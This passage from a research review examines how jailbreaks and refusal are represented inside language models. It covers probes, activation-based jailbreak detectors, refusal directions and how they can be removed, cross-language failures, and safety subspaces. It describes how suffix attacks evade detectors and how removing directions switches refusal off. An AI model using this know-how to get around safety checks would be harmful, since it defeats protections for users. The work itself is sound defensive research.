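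Ball and colleagues also tested whether different types of attack have something in common. They averaged the change in activation that each type causes to get a "jailbreak vector" for that type. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations during attacks that had previously succeeded. In Qwen, this cut the average success rate from 100% to below 1%, whichever type the vector came from. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 61%. Vectors from attacks that use competing objectives also worked against attacks that use mismatched generalization, and vice versa, so both classes seem to rely on a shared component. The experiment doesn't show that this component is a loss of the harmfulness signal.

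In *JailbreakLens* (November 2024), He, Xu and colleagues followed seven attack methods through every layer of five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. At each layer, they trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell harmful prompts from harmless rewrites of the same prompts. In Llama-2 7B, the probes were almost 99% accurate from about the tenth layer onwards.

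In the first ten or so layers, the probes classified most attacks as safe, but they were also least reliable there. In the last ten layers of Llama-2 7B, they still classified an attack as safe if it wrapped the request in a story or a programming task, but they classified evolved rewordings and model-written attacks as harmful. Lin and colleagues, however, had found that successful model-written attacks on the same model were 68% of the way to the harmless prompts. The two teams used different attack prompts and different harmful and harmless examples, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

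### Jailbreaks in a region of their own

The 2024 studies mostly placed attacks on a line between harmful and harmless requests. Several studies from 2026 found that attacks also differ from both kinds of request.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* examined three models with 7 to 19 billion parameters that process both images and text. In the main analysis, the prompts' text was openly harmful, and adding an image got the model to comply. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, even a blank image raised attack success by about 28% on one test set.

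In a PCA plot for this model, the first component separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, whether or not the model had refused, and the second separated refusals from jailbreaks. The three groups were also distinct in the full activation space. Jailbreaks clustered tightly around their own average, with refusals and harmless inputs much further from it, and linear probes sorted the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. Many of the harmful replies also included a warning about the request.

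These results contradict the simple idea that a jailbreak is indistinguishable from a safe request inside the model. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks that work through wording. The text in this experiment stated its harmful purpose plainly, so it's unsurprising that the model still carried a signal of harm.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) studied jailbreaks written in ordinary language, mostly role play and instructions to ignore safety rules. They compressed the activations of eight models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters into 20 numbers per prompt and trained a classifier on them. The classifier distinguished jailbreak prompts from benign ones well in every model, starting from early layers.

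The eight models included pretrained ones that had never learned to refuse, so safety training can't be the source of the signal that the classifier used in them. Jailbreak prompts of this kind have a recognizable style, which any competent language model probably represents. The classifier may therefore have learned what jailbreak prompts usually look like, which need not have anything to do with what makes a model refuse. Kadali and Papalexakis did not test attacks optimized by computer search, such as adversarial suffixes, which look quite different.

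They also used the classifier to interfere with attacks on a version of Llama-3.1 8B with its refusals removed. When the classifier found strong signs of a jailbreak in a layer, they skipped that layer. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of 100 benign prompts properly. But they counted a jailbreak as stopped even if the reply was incoherent, so the result shows that the model needed the skipped layers to give a harmful answer, not that it had regained the ability to refuse.

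In *TERM* (November 2026), Dang, Zhang and colleagues plotted seven families of jailbreak in Llama-3.1 8B, using what the twelfth block adds to the residual stream, averaged over up to the first eight steps of generating a reply. The families were scattered over several regions. Some formed their own clusters, while others overlapped with benign prompts, including harmless requests that sound dangerous.

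This scatter doesn't directly test the claim that successful attacks look safe, because the plots group prompts by family and not by whether they worked. Success varied widely between families. Without any added defense, the model blocked 61% of the attacks in one family and none of the attacks in another family that hid requests in a cipher.

### Close along some directions, unusual along others

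These findings can all be true. An activation has thousands of dimensions, and refusal may depend on only a few directions. An attack's activation can have too small a component along those directions to trigger refusal and still be far from the activations of ordinary safe requests along others.

We can add a third number to the earlier worked example to represent how strangely a prompt is written. The safe input becomes (1, 0, 0) and the unsafe one (0.6, 0.8, 0). As before, ΔW adds an output of twice the second number, and the model refuses when that output exceeds 0.5.

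| Input | Added by ΔW | Response | Distance from safe input | Distance from unsafe input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1, 0, 0) | 0 | Answers | 0 | 0.89 |
| Unsafe (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.6 | Refuses | 0.89 | 0 |
| Attack (0.77, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | Answers | 0.67 | 0.87 |

The attack gets an answer because its second number is small. A probe could still pick it out easily from the third number, which ΔW ignores. The attack is closer to the safe input than to the other one, but it isn't very close to either. It is therefore correct to say both that the attack looks fairly safe when only the second number is measured and that it differs from both other inputs when a probe is trained on all three.

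Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, built a detector on nearly this principle. They wrote thousands of prompts that combined the same goals with different framings, meaning the ways in which a prompt presents a goal. From these, a small network learned to split a model's activation into one vector for the goal and another for the framing. The detector uses only the framing vector. Farzam and colleagues collected these vectors for about 1,200 benign prompts, rescaled them so that they varied equally in every direction, and identified the directions that had originally held 80% of the variation. The score of a new prompt x is

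s(x) = ‖z − Pz‖²

where z is its rescaled framing vector and Pz is the part of z that lies in those main directions. The score is large when a prompt departs from the average benign prompt in ways that benign prompts rarely do. Any prompt that scores above the level expected for 95% of benign ones counts as a possible jailbreak.

This detector was 81% accurate on Vicuna 7B and 80% accurate on Llama-2 7B, compared with 60% and 73% for an earlier activation-based method. But goal and framing were far from fully separated. In Vicuna, differences in framing explained 26% of the variation in the framing vector and differences in goal explained 19%, so the detector may have picked up some harmful goals as well as strange framings.

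The most direct evidence that an attack can look both safe and unusual comes from *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026), which tested existing detectors. One of them, MTK, compares each new prompt with 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it counts the harmful references that are closer to the new prompt than the nearest benign ones are. It then flags prompts whose pattern across the layers is unusual for a benign prompt.

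In Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Vicuna 7B, prompts with a certain adversarial suffix had fewer harmful references nearby than benign prompts, so by this measure they looked safer. That was itself unusual, and on Llama-3 MTK gave a suffix prompt a higher anomaly score than a benign prompt in 92% of random pairings. This percentage is the AUROC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a detector that ranks every attack above every benign prompt.

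The suffix seems to have caused the shift. With thresholds set to flag about 5% of benign prompts, MTK caught 97% of 850 harmful requests on Llama-3 without a suffix and 0.7% with one. On Mistral 7B, it caught nearly all of them with or without the suffix. The result shows how a suffix can change activations, but some of the disguised prompts may have failed as attacks, because Tehabsim and colleagues counted prompts whether or not they produced a harmful answer.

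### What plots and comparison sets can hide

Much of the evidence on whether jailbreaks look safe consists of two- or three-dimensional plots. Lin and colleagues fitted PCA to harmful and harmless prompts only, then projected the attacks onto the resulting plane. This is a reasonable way to find a harm signal, but it discards anything that varies only among attacks. In the worked example, the safe and unsafe inputs have the same third number, so this method would drop it. The attack would appear at (0.77, 0.2), only 0.30 from the safe input, although the true distance is 0.67.

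Real plots also omit much of the variation between prompts. For Llama-2 7B, the two dimensions that Lin and colleagues plotted captured 50.4% of the variation among the harmful and harmless prompts. The plot omitted the rest, along with an unknown share of the variation among attacks. Two groups that overlap in a plot may therefore be far apart in the full space. Groups that are separate in a plot are also separate in the full space, but the gap may reflect something other than harm.

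Dang and colleagues fitted PCA separately for each plot. They used four sets of benign prompts (harmless instructions, school mathematics problems, general requests and a mixture), and the arrangement of the attacks changed with the set. PCA's axes depend on the directions in which the plotted prompts vary, so changing the benign prompts can move the attacks on the plot even if the model processes them the same way. They also used t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighboring points together but doesn't preserve the distances between clusters. They treat all the plots as qualitative and say the plots can't settle whether a shared safety direction exists in the full space.

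The choice of benign prompts affects measurements as well as visualizations. In another test, Dang and colleagues used a score for how widely a model spreads its attention to distinguish harmful requests from school mathematics problems. At the best layers, the AUROC was close to 100% across nine models. But these two kinds of prompt differ in much more than harmfulness, so the result may partly reflect those other differences.

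In a better comparison set, the harmful and harmless prompts would differ only in harm. Lin and colleagues chose prompts of similar length and format for this reason, and both Ball and colleagues and He and colleagues had a language model rewrite each harmful prompt as a harmless one. But these sets mostly lack harmless prompts with the elaborate wording of a jailbreak. Without those, a researcher can't tell whether an attack stands out because of its harmful request or its elaborate wording.

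### Detecting attacks absent from training

If jailbreaks differ from safe requests in some consistent way, a probe trained on known examples should also detect new kinds of jailbreak. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, using twelve families of attack and four detectors based on activations or gradients. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 benign and 800 harmful prompts, which included none of the test attacks.

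In practice, a detector also needs a strict threshold, because a service with a million benign requests a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10,000 at 1%. The table gives the linear probe's averages over the twelve families, with thresholds set on prompts from real users.

| Model | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false alarms | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
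|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama-3 8B | 94% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna 7B | 89% | 40% | 19% |

The 42% on Llama-3 was the best average that any of the four detectors reached at the 1% level. Despite that average, the same probe on Llama-3 caught none of the suffix attacks discussed above, even at the 5% level, and its AUROC for them was 59%, little better than guessing. A simple text filter, which flags passages to which a language model assigns low probability, caught all of the suffix attacks on three of the four models but did badly on attacks written in fluent language.

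Thresholds also transferred poorly. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK to flag 5% of prompts from a curated set of instructions, it flagged between 12% and 27% of benign prompts from real users, depending on the model. Real users' prompts are less tidy than curated instructions, and that untidiness caused some of the false alarms.

To help MTK catch the suffix attack, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its harmful references with prompts built like that attack. On Llama-3, detection of the suffix attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection fell for both the suffix attack (from 44% to 32%) and the other families (from 47% to 10%). If all jailbreaks shared one clear signature in the activations MTK uses, adding examples of one family would probably not weaken detection of the rest. The tests also used only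 published attacks, and someone who knew about a detector could design prompts to avoid it.

The evidence about where jailbreak prompts fall in a model's internal representations comes from open models with 0.5 to 19 billion parameters, mostly those with 7 or 8 billion. For commercial models, researchers have instead published results on detecting harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google has not disclosed. The work informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

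Kramár and colleagues trained the probes on activations from a middle layer and kept jailbreaks out of the training data to test the probes on an unfamiliar kind of input. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash itself did when prompted to act as a classifier, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing only the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. But the researchers say their techniques do not fully solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs such as jailbreaks, or significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense.

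*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which appeared ten months later, also trained probes for cyber misuse, using labels from a language model judge. It does not establish whether such probes would transfer to other deployed systems.

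## How many directions safety training uses

Arditi and colleagues could switch refusal on and off with a single direction, and in Jain and colleagues' small model, one direction accounted for about 62% of the unsafe cluster's spread. Yet several studies from 2025 and 2026 report more than one refusal direction, sometimes in the same models. Much of the conflict arises because some researchers count the directions that training changes, others count those that predict whether a model will refuse, and others count those needed to control refusal.

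These counts can differ even in a simple model. Suppose safety training adds two directions to a model, with signals x and y, and the model refuses whenever x + y exceeds 4. Harmful requests produce (3, 3) and harmless ones produce (0, 0). Either signal alone predicts every refusal, and changing x alone is enough to control refusal. Setting x to zero on a harmful request lowers the total to 3, so the model complies, and adding 5 to x on a harmless request raises the total to 5, so the model refuses. The same is true of y, so finding one direction that controls refusal doesn't show that it is the only one.

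### Measuring what training added

Pan and colleagues counted the directions that training changes. At each layer, they recorded the activations of the training prompts before and after safety fine-tuning, at the position of the first generated token. They then looked for the matrix W and the vector b that best predict the new activation from the old one, x:

new activation ≈ Wx + b

If fine-tuning changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. W − I therefore describes the part of the change that depends on a prompt's activation, and b describes any shift common to all prompts. Pan and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to W − I and use its input directions, which play the same role as those of ΔW in the small model.

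They applied this to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They gave it additional safety fine-tuning, by supervised training or DPO, on 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts included plain requests and versions rewritten with known jailbreak methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the model's replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05.

After supervised training, the effective rank of W − I was 1 in the first ten layers, at every threshold Pan and colleagues tried. It peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. An effective rank of 1 shows only that one direction dominated whatever change there was. Pan and colleagues conclude that training added and strengthened nothing in the early layers, but effective rank doesn't measure the size of a change, and 1 is the lowest value any change can have.

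With DPO, the effective rank kept rising up to the last layer. Pan and colleagues suspect that the preference pairs led to more varied outputs. This is plausible because the DPO version taught the model whole replies, while the supervised version taught it to label each prompt as safe or unsafe, so the last layer only had to distinguish two outputs. The effective rank may therefore partly reflect the kind of output the model was trained to give, and the small model's null token raises the same doubt.

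The exact list of directions is also uncertain. Each activation in this model has 4,096 numbers, so each row of W has 4,096 unknowns, but the training set had only 2,600 prompts. Many different matrices would fit those prompts perfectly, and the directions, especially the weaker ones, could depend on which matrix the fitting procedure produces.

Pan and colleagues present a theorem that every direction found this way contributes to the training objective, provided that training has converged. They argue that removing a useless direction wouldn't make the model worse at the objective, which would contradict convergence. But a model can be as good as possible at its objective and still contain something useless. Experiments that remove a direction and observe the model's behavior are better evidence that the direction matters.

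### A dominant direction and smaller ones

In the later layers, the strongest direction of W − I and the usual refusal direction, computed from contrasting prompts, both predicted refusals with high accuracy. In the early layers, the refusal direction did better. Pan and colleagues then tested the best predictor among the 100 strongest directions at each layer. Its accuracy came closer to that of the refusal direction, even though all 100 were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction.

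They take this as evidence for their view that the refusal direction is a sum of many separate safety features. This is geometrically possible, since a vector made of equal parts of 100 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each. Choosing the best of 100 candidates inflates the result, but when they made the same choice among directions taken from the activations themselves, instead of from the change in activations, even the best ones predicted refusals poorly.

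Pan and colleagues interpreted the directions using relevance propagation, which divides a direction's strength among the input tokens, or the directions in earlier layers, that contributed to it. At layer 14, the dominant direction responded mainly to the harmful subject of a request. Smaller directions responded to features of known attack styles. One responded to words that set up a fictional scenario, and another to the name of a chatbot, which is common in role-play attacks.

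These smaller directions influenced the dominant direction at layer 25, which controls refusal. The role-play direction strengthened it (relevance 0.09) and the fiction direction weakened it (−0.11), but both had far less effect than the dominant direction at layer 14 (0.52). So a fictional framing still made refusal somewhat less likely, even though the training data included such attacks.

Removing individual directions gave the clearest result. The sixth direction at layer 14 responded to a combination of cues typical of model-written attacks. Without it, the fine-tuned model no longer refused those attacks but still refused the other attack families. Removing the dominant direction at layer 25 made the model stop refusing altogether. Neither removal did much general damage, as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. On answers to ordinary instructions,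 perplexity rose from 6.59 to 7.32 without the layer 14 direction and to 7.04 without the layer 25 direction. It had been 7.10 before the additional training.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues removed most of the smaller directions together, keeping the dominant one and any that correlated strongly with harmfulness. The model refused less often, even though the activations of harmful prompts had moved along the dominant direction away from those of harmless prompts. This seems inconsistent with the idea that refusals fail only when a harmful prompt's activation resembles that of a harmless one. Perhaps later layers detect a harmful request only when its activation falls within a certain range, and the activation can leave that range on either side.

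### Harm or the look of an attack

Pan and colleagues also varied the number of attack examples in the training data. With 160 examples of each attack, the success rate of model-written attacks fell from 82% to 5%, while prompts stripped of the familiar cues still succeeded 30% of the time, down from 77%.

They suggest that the model learned spurious correlations during safety training, meaning features that accompany harm in the training data but don't make a request harmful. The smaller directions are consistent with this, since a fictional scenario or a chatbot's name is harmless in itself. If the model relies on such cues to refuse an attack, it may answer the same request when they are absent.

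The size of the remaining weakness depends on the measure. When Pan and colleagues scored how harmful the replies were, DPO lowered the score for cue-stripped prompts from 0.68 to 0.21, while supervised training lowered it to 0.03, which almost eliminated the weakness by this measure.

The dataset may also have encouraged the shortcut. Pan and colleagues took the harmless examples from a collection of acceptable requests that sound dangerous, and used them without any jailbreak framing. Jailbreak framing was therefore a reliable sign of harm in this data, and nothing in training discouraged the model from relying on it. Training on a dataset that also put harmless requests into those framings would show whether the shortcut comes from safety fine-tuning in general or from this choice of examples.

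Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already learned to refuse many plain harmful requests before the experiment. The matrix W − I captures only what changed afterwards, so it would miss features the model already had, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Their evidence therefore concerns what a safety-tuned model learns from additional attack examples. Meta's original safety training may have relied on surface cues just as much, or less.

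### Many directions that each control refusal

Pan and colleagues started from the change that training had made. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used gradient descent to search finished chat models for directions that control refusal. Adding such a direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. The search also required that removing the direction barely change the replies to harmless requests.

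The optimized direction was about as effective at switching refusal off as the usual difference of averages, and it had fewer side effects. Removing the difference of averages from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference of averages apparently includes something besides refusal.

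Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with no negative weights. In the example, the cone consists of x, y and every direction between them. Adding any direction in the cone to a harmless request with a strength of 5 causes a refusal, and removing any of them from a harmful request prevents a refusal. A direction that combines x with negative y lies outside the cone, and adding it has no effect on refusal because it leaves the total unchanged.

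Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The count of five is imprecise, because when they drew 256 random directions from each cone, the weakest controlled refusal less well as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was faster in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, going beyond four dimensions brought no further benefit.

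Perpendicular directions can also belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions from Gemma 2 2B, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between mix the two. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged throughout the network. They still found several refusal directions that met this condition, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last.

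In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these independent directions together stopped more refusals than removing one, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the usual refusal direction. This suggests that the independent directions affect at least partly different mechanisms. Removing several of the usual directions, taken from different layers, gave no improvement.

A direction that can control refusal may still play no part in how the model ordinarily decides whether to refuse. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text could affect one of the independent directions by optimizing adversarial suffixes to weaken it. The suffixes weakened the direction, and the model complied with 36% of harmful requests, about as often as when the researchers removed the direction directly. But the optimization also rewarded compliance, so weakening the direction may not have caused all of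 these failures.

### Why one direction can still be enough

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) define the steering dimensionality of a behavior as the smallest number of directions that can reliably induce and suppress it. Using fewer should give weaker control, and using more should add little. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

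One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both models. Several different directions also worked about equally well, as one would expect if refusal directions form a cone. Cone dimension therefore measures how much choice there is among effective directions, while steering dimensionality measures how many of them a person must use at once. In the example with x and y, the cone has two dimensions and the steering dimensionality is 1.

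The researchers extracted directions in three ways, and only PCA failed to give effective control on Llama. This is unsurprising because PCA subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts before looking for directions, and the usual method uses that difference.

However, five directions could not reliably control refusals when an instruction told the model to refuse every request. Removing them had little effect in Llama and made many replies incoherent in Qwen. Han Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry than safety refusal.

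A difference in method could also explain this. The study computed the safety directions from activations at the end of a request, before any reply, but computed the general directions from activations at the end of a complete reply, when the model had already refused or complied. The general directions may therefore reflect a finished refusal without being able to cause one. The study also used only 50 test prompts per setting.

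*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to requests that are too vague to answer. Pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but distinct. Whichever direction was added, the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, at similar rates. Their effects differed mostly in the wording of the refusals. For example, some directions produced moral objections, and others produced short expressions of confusion.

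This similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At the strengths used in the main comparison, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything, which would hide differences between the directions. Removing a direction computed from one kind of refusal usually stopped less than 20% of refusals in a mixed test set, while removing a single direction computed from all eleven kinds stopped between 70% and 87%, depending on the model. One direction can control many kinds of refusal, but only if it is computed from a broad enough set of examples.

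### A shared direction across languages

A harmful request in a language absent from the refusal examples is a standard case of mismatched generalization, but the model can still have a refusal direction for that language. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated English prompts into 13 other languages and computed refusal directions for several of them. Removing the English direction made models comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction had much the same effect, and all these directions were roughly parallel.

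Without any intervention, however, the models refused much less reliably in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. If the model can refuse in the same way in every language, the failures must start at some step before the refusal.

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares an activation's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. The score is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap. Llama scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German, which fits the explanation. But Yoruba prompts were better separated than German ones, with a score of 0.32, even though the model complied over twenty times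 as often in Yoruba.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) offers a better explanation, based on tests of three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of text on the web, but only 43.9% in those with very little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A single harmfulness direction computed from the well-represented languages still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts in the others, with an AUROC above 85% in most of them. But harmful prompts in those other languages had smaller projections on it.

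Suppose, with made-up numbers, that harmful requests in English have a projection of 10, harmless ones have 2, and the model refuses anything above 6. In Swahili, harmful requests have a projection of 5 and harmless ones have 1. A threshold of 3 would separate the Swahili requests, but the model's threshold is still 6, so it answers the harmful ones too.

This is compatible with the low silhouette scores, which depend on distances in the whole activation space. Two groups can be close together in that space and still be easy to distinguish along one direction.

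Aziz and colleagues also tested whether adjusting the threshold helps. They trained a classifier on harmfulness signals from the well-represented languages and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. During generation, they added the harmfulness direction for prompts the classifier judged harmful and removed it for those judged harmless. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. A weak signal was therefore part of the problem, but some harmful prompts still got an answer with the direction added.

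Across languages, mismatched generalization seems to happen largely because the harm signal is too weak to trigger a shared refusal mechanism. Jain and colleagues found something similar in their small model, where ΔW responded only weakly to operators left out of safety fine-tuning. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Aziz and colleagues measured activations rather than how training changed the weights. Translation is also a favorable case for detecting harm, since models often represent the same meaning similarly in different languages. A request in an unusual encoding may not produce even a weak harm signal.

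The shared direction also has limits across languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the English direction raised compliance to about 98% or more in all three. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English from 5% to 93%, but removing the Bashkir direction raised it only to 6%. The model already complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, so the prompts in those languages may have contained too little refusal signal to yield a usable direction.

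Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages don't reliably control refusal in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The Bashkir result may partly reflect the choice of layer. Ivanova extracted the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but the two were most similar around layers 35 to 40. The prompts were also machine-translated, and Ivanova, who isn't a native speaker of Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian.

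## Whether these subspaces belong to safety alone

A direction that controls refusal can also affect a model's other behavior. This matters to developers who fine-tune a safety-tuned model for a new purpose, because such training often weakens its refusals. If some directions affected only safety, a developer could keep them fixed and train everything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in the weights and activations of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They found none and concluded that safety is entangled with what a model learns in general.

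### Four searches for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues started with two candidate subspaces. The first consists of the main output directions of the difference between a company's chat model and its pretrained version. For the second, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on answers labeled safe in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and took the main output directions of the resulting change.

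They then trained the chat model further, either on 20,000 mathematics problems or on 4,000 harmful answers. From the resulting weight change Δ, they kept only the part in the candidate subspace:

kept part = PΔ

Here P is the projection onto that subspace. They added the kept part to the chat model and, as a control, did the same with an equal number of random directions.

A subspace that belonged to safety alone should contain a larger share of the change from harmful training than of the change from mathematics training. Measured by squared size, the candidate subspace contained about the same share of both, and no more than random directions did. But the part of the change inside the candidate subspace usually affected the model's behavior more than the part inside random directions. The table gives results for a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is measured on GSM8K, a test of school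 mathematics, after mathematics training. Harmfulness is GPT-4o-mini's average rating, from 1 to 5, of replies to harmful requests after harmful training.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Candidate part | Random part | Whole change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | Accuracy | 13% | 21% | 17% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2 7B | Accuracy | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% |
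| Llama-2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Accuracy | 74% | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Harmfulness | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 2.12 |

In Llama-3.2 1B, the candidate part produced 35% of the full gain in accuracy and 39% of the full rise in harmfulness, about twice the random part's share of each. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that any weight change in these directions has a large effect, whether useful or harmful.

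The 7-billion-parameter models fit this interpretation less well. In Llama-2, the candidate part produced 36% of the rise in harmfulness and the random part only 10%, but for accuracy the figures were 40% and 30%. In Qwen, the candidate part raised harmfulness but not accuracy. A one-point difference in accuracy could be noise, but these results leave open the possibility that some directions matter more to safety than to mathematics.

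A quarter of the directions is also a large number, 1,024 for a matrix with 4,096 outputs. With only 1% of the directions, about 40, harmfulness in Llama-2 rose only from 1.74 to 1.81. Harmful training therefore did not work mainly through the few strongest directions of the change that produced the chat model.

In the second experiment, a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues tried to make the resulting weight change less harmful by removing the candidate subspace from it. They report that harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Removing the candidate directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and it did not reduce harmfulness any faster.

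The tables for this experiment seem to show the reverse operation, because their captions describe keeping the directions and their scores rise with the number of directions. Even if they do, the candidate subspace has no special role in Llama-2, because with half the directions, harmfulness was 2.15 and accuracy was 25% for both candidate and random directions.

These experiments tested only particular candidates, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared whole weight changes with each other. They first find the main directions of each matrix, whose number, k, is its effective rank at a chosen threshold. The overlap of matrices V and W is then

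overlap = (sum of (vᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs of main directions) / min(k_V, k_W)

The overlap score is 0 when the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when the smaller lies inside the larger. For random subspaces with k_V and k_W directions in a d-dimensional space, its expected value is max(k_V, k_W)/d. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 0.0002 for two single directions but 0.24 for subspaces with 1,000 and 500 directions.

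If safety had its own subspace, the change that made a model safe and the change that made it harmful should share it. Every pair of changes overlapped more than chance, but in the chat models, the changes from harmful tuning and math tuning overlapped most. In the models that Ponkshe and colleagues had tuned for safety themselves, the changes from safety tuning and math tuning overlapped most. Their conclusions also held for a small Llama model that they tuned with DPO.

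In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations, recorded at the last generated token for 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics problems. The results were similar for earlier tokens, and when harmless prompts from a dataset about refusals replaced the mathematics problems.

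### High overlap with clear separation

A clear boundary can separate harmful from harmless prompts even when their subspaces overlap heavily. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, and harmless prompts average (0, 0) while harmful ones average (0, 1). Both groups have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second.

The first axis accounts for 9/9.01 of the harmless group's squared size, or 99.9%. It accounts for 9/10.01 of the harmful group's, or 89.9%, because that group's average adds 1 along the second axis. At a threshold of 85%, each group therefore has one main direction, the first axis, and the overlap is 1, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

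Yet the line halfway between the two groups' averages, at 0.5 on the second axis, is five standard deviations from each average. If the groups are normally distributed, fewer than one prompt in a million falls on the wrong side. Raising the threshold doesn't reveal this gap either. Even when the second axis becomes a main direction of the harmful group, the overlap stays at 1 because the harmless group's only main direction still lies inside the harmful group's subspace.

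The measure compares the directions in which each group's activations are large, whereas the usual refusal direction comes from the difference between the groups' averages. Real prompts vary in topic, length and style, and this variation can easily be much larger than the difference due to harm. Probes by He and colleagues told harmful prompts from harmless rewrites with almost 99% accuracy in Llama-2 7B, one of the models that Ponkshe and colleagues studied. So their claim that safety is "not linearly separable" is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase. Their activation results support the weaker claim that harmful prompts don't have a subspace to themselves.

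The weight comparisons have a similar limit because they measure only the overlap of output directions. In the earlier worked example, the safety update ΔW takes an input (a, b) and adds 2b to the third output, and the model refuses when that output exceeds 0.5. Suppose the update from later training on mathematics subtracts 2a from the same output. Both updates have the single output direction (0, 0, 1), so their overlap is 1, even though they respond to different inputs.

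| Input | Third output after safety training | After mathematics training | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1, 0) | 0 | −2 | Answers |
| Unsafe (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0.4 | Now answers |

The safety update ΔW still responds to the unsafe input but not to the safe one, as Jain and colleagues found in their small model. Mathematics training has nevertheless undone its effect, because the two updates share an output. A model can therefore have both entangled outputs and a selective safety update, and the entanglement would help explain why harmless training weakens refusals.

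### Controlling refusal in one model

In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that strongly affect refusal in one fixed model, at particular layers and for particular prompts. They call this local controllability. They dispute the stronger assumption that a small, stable subspace encodes safety and nothing else. Such a subspace would survive further training, and a developer could edit it without affecting the model's other abilities.

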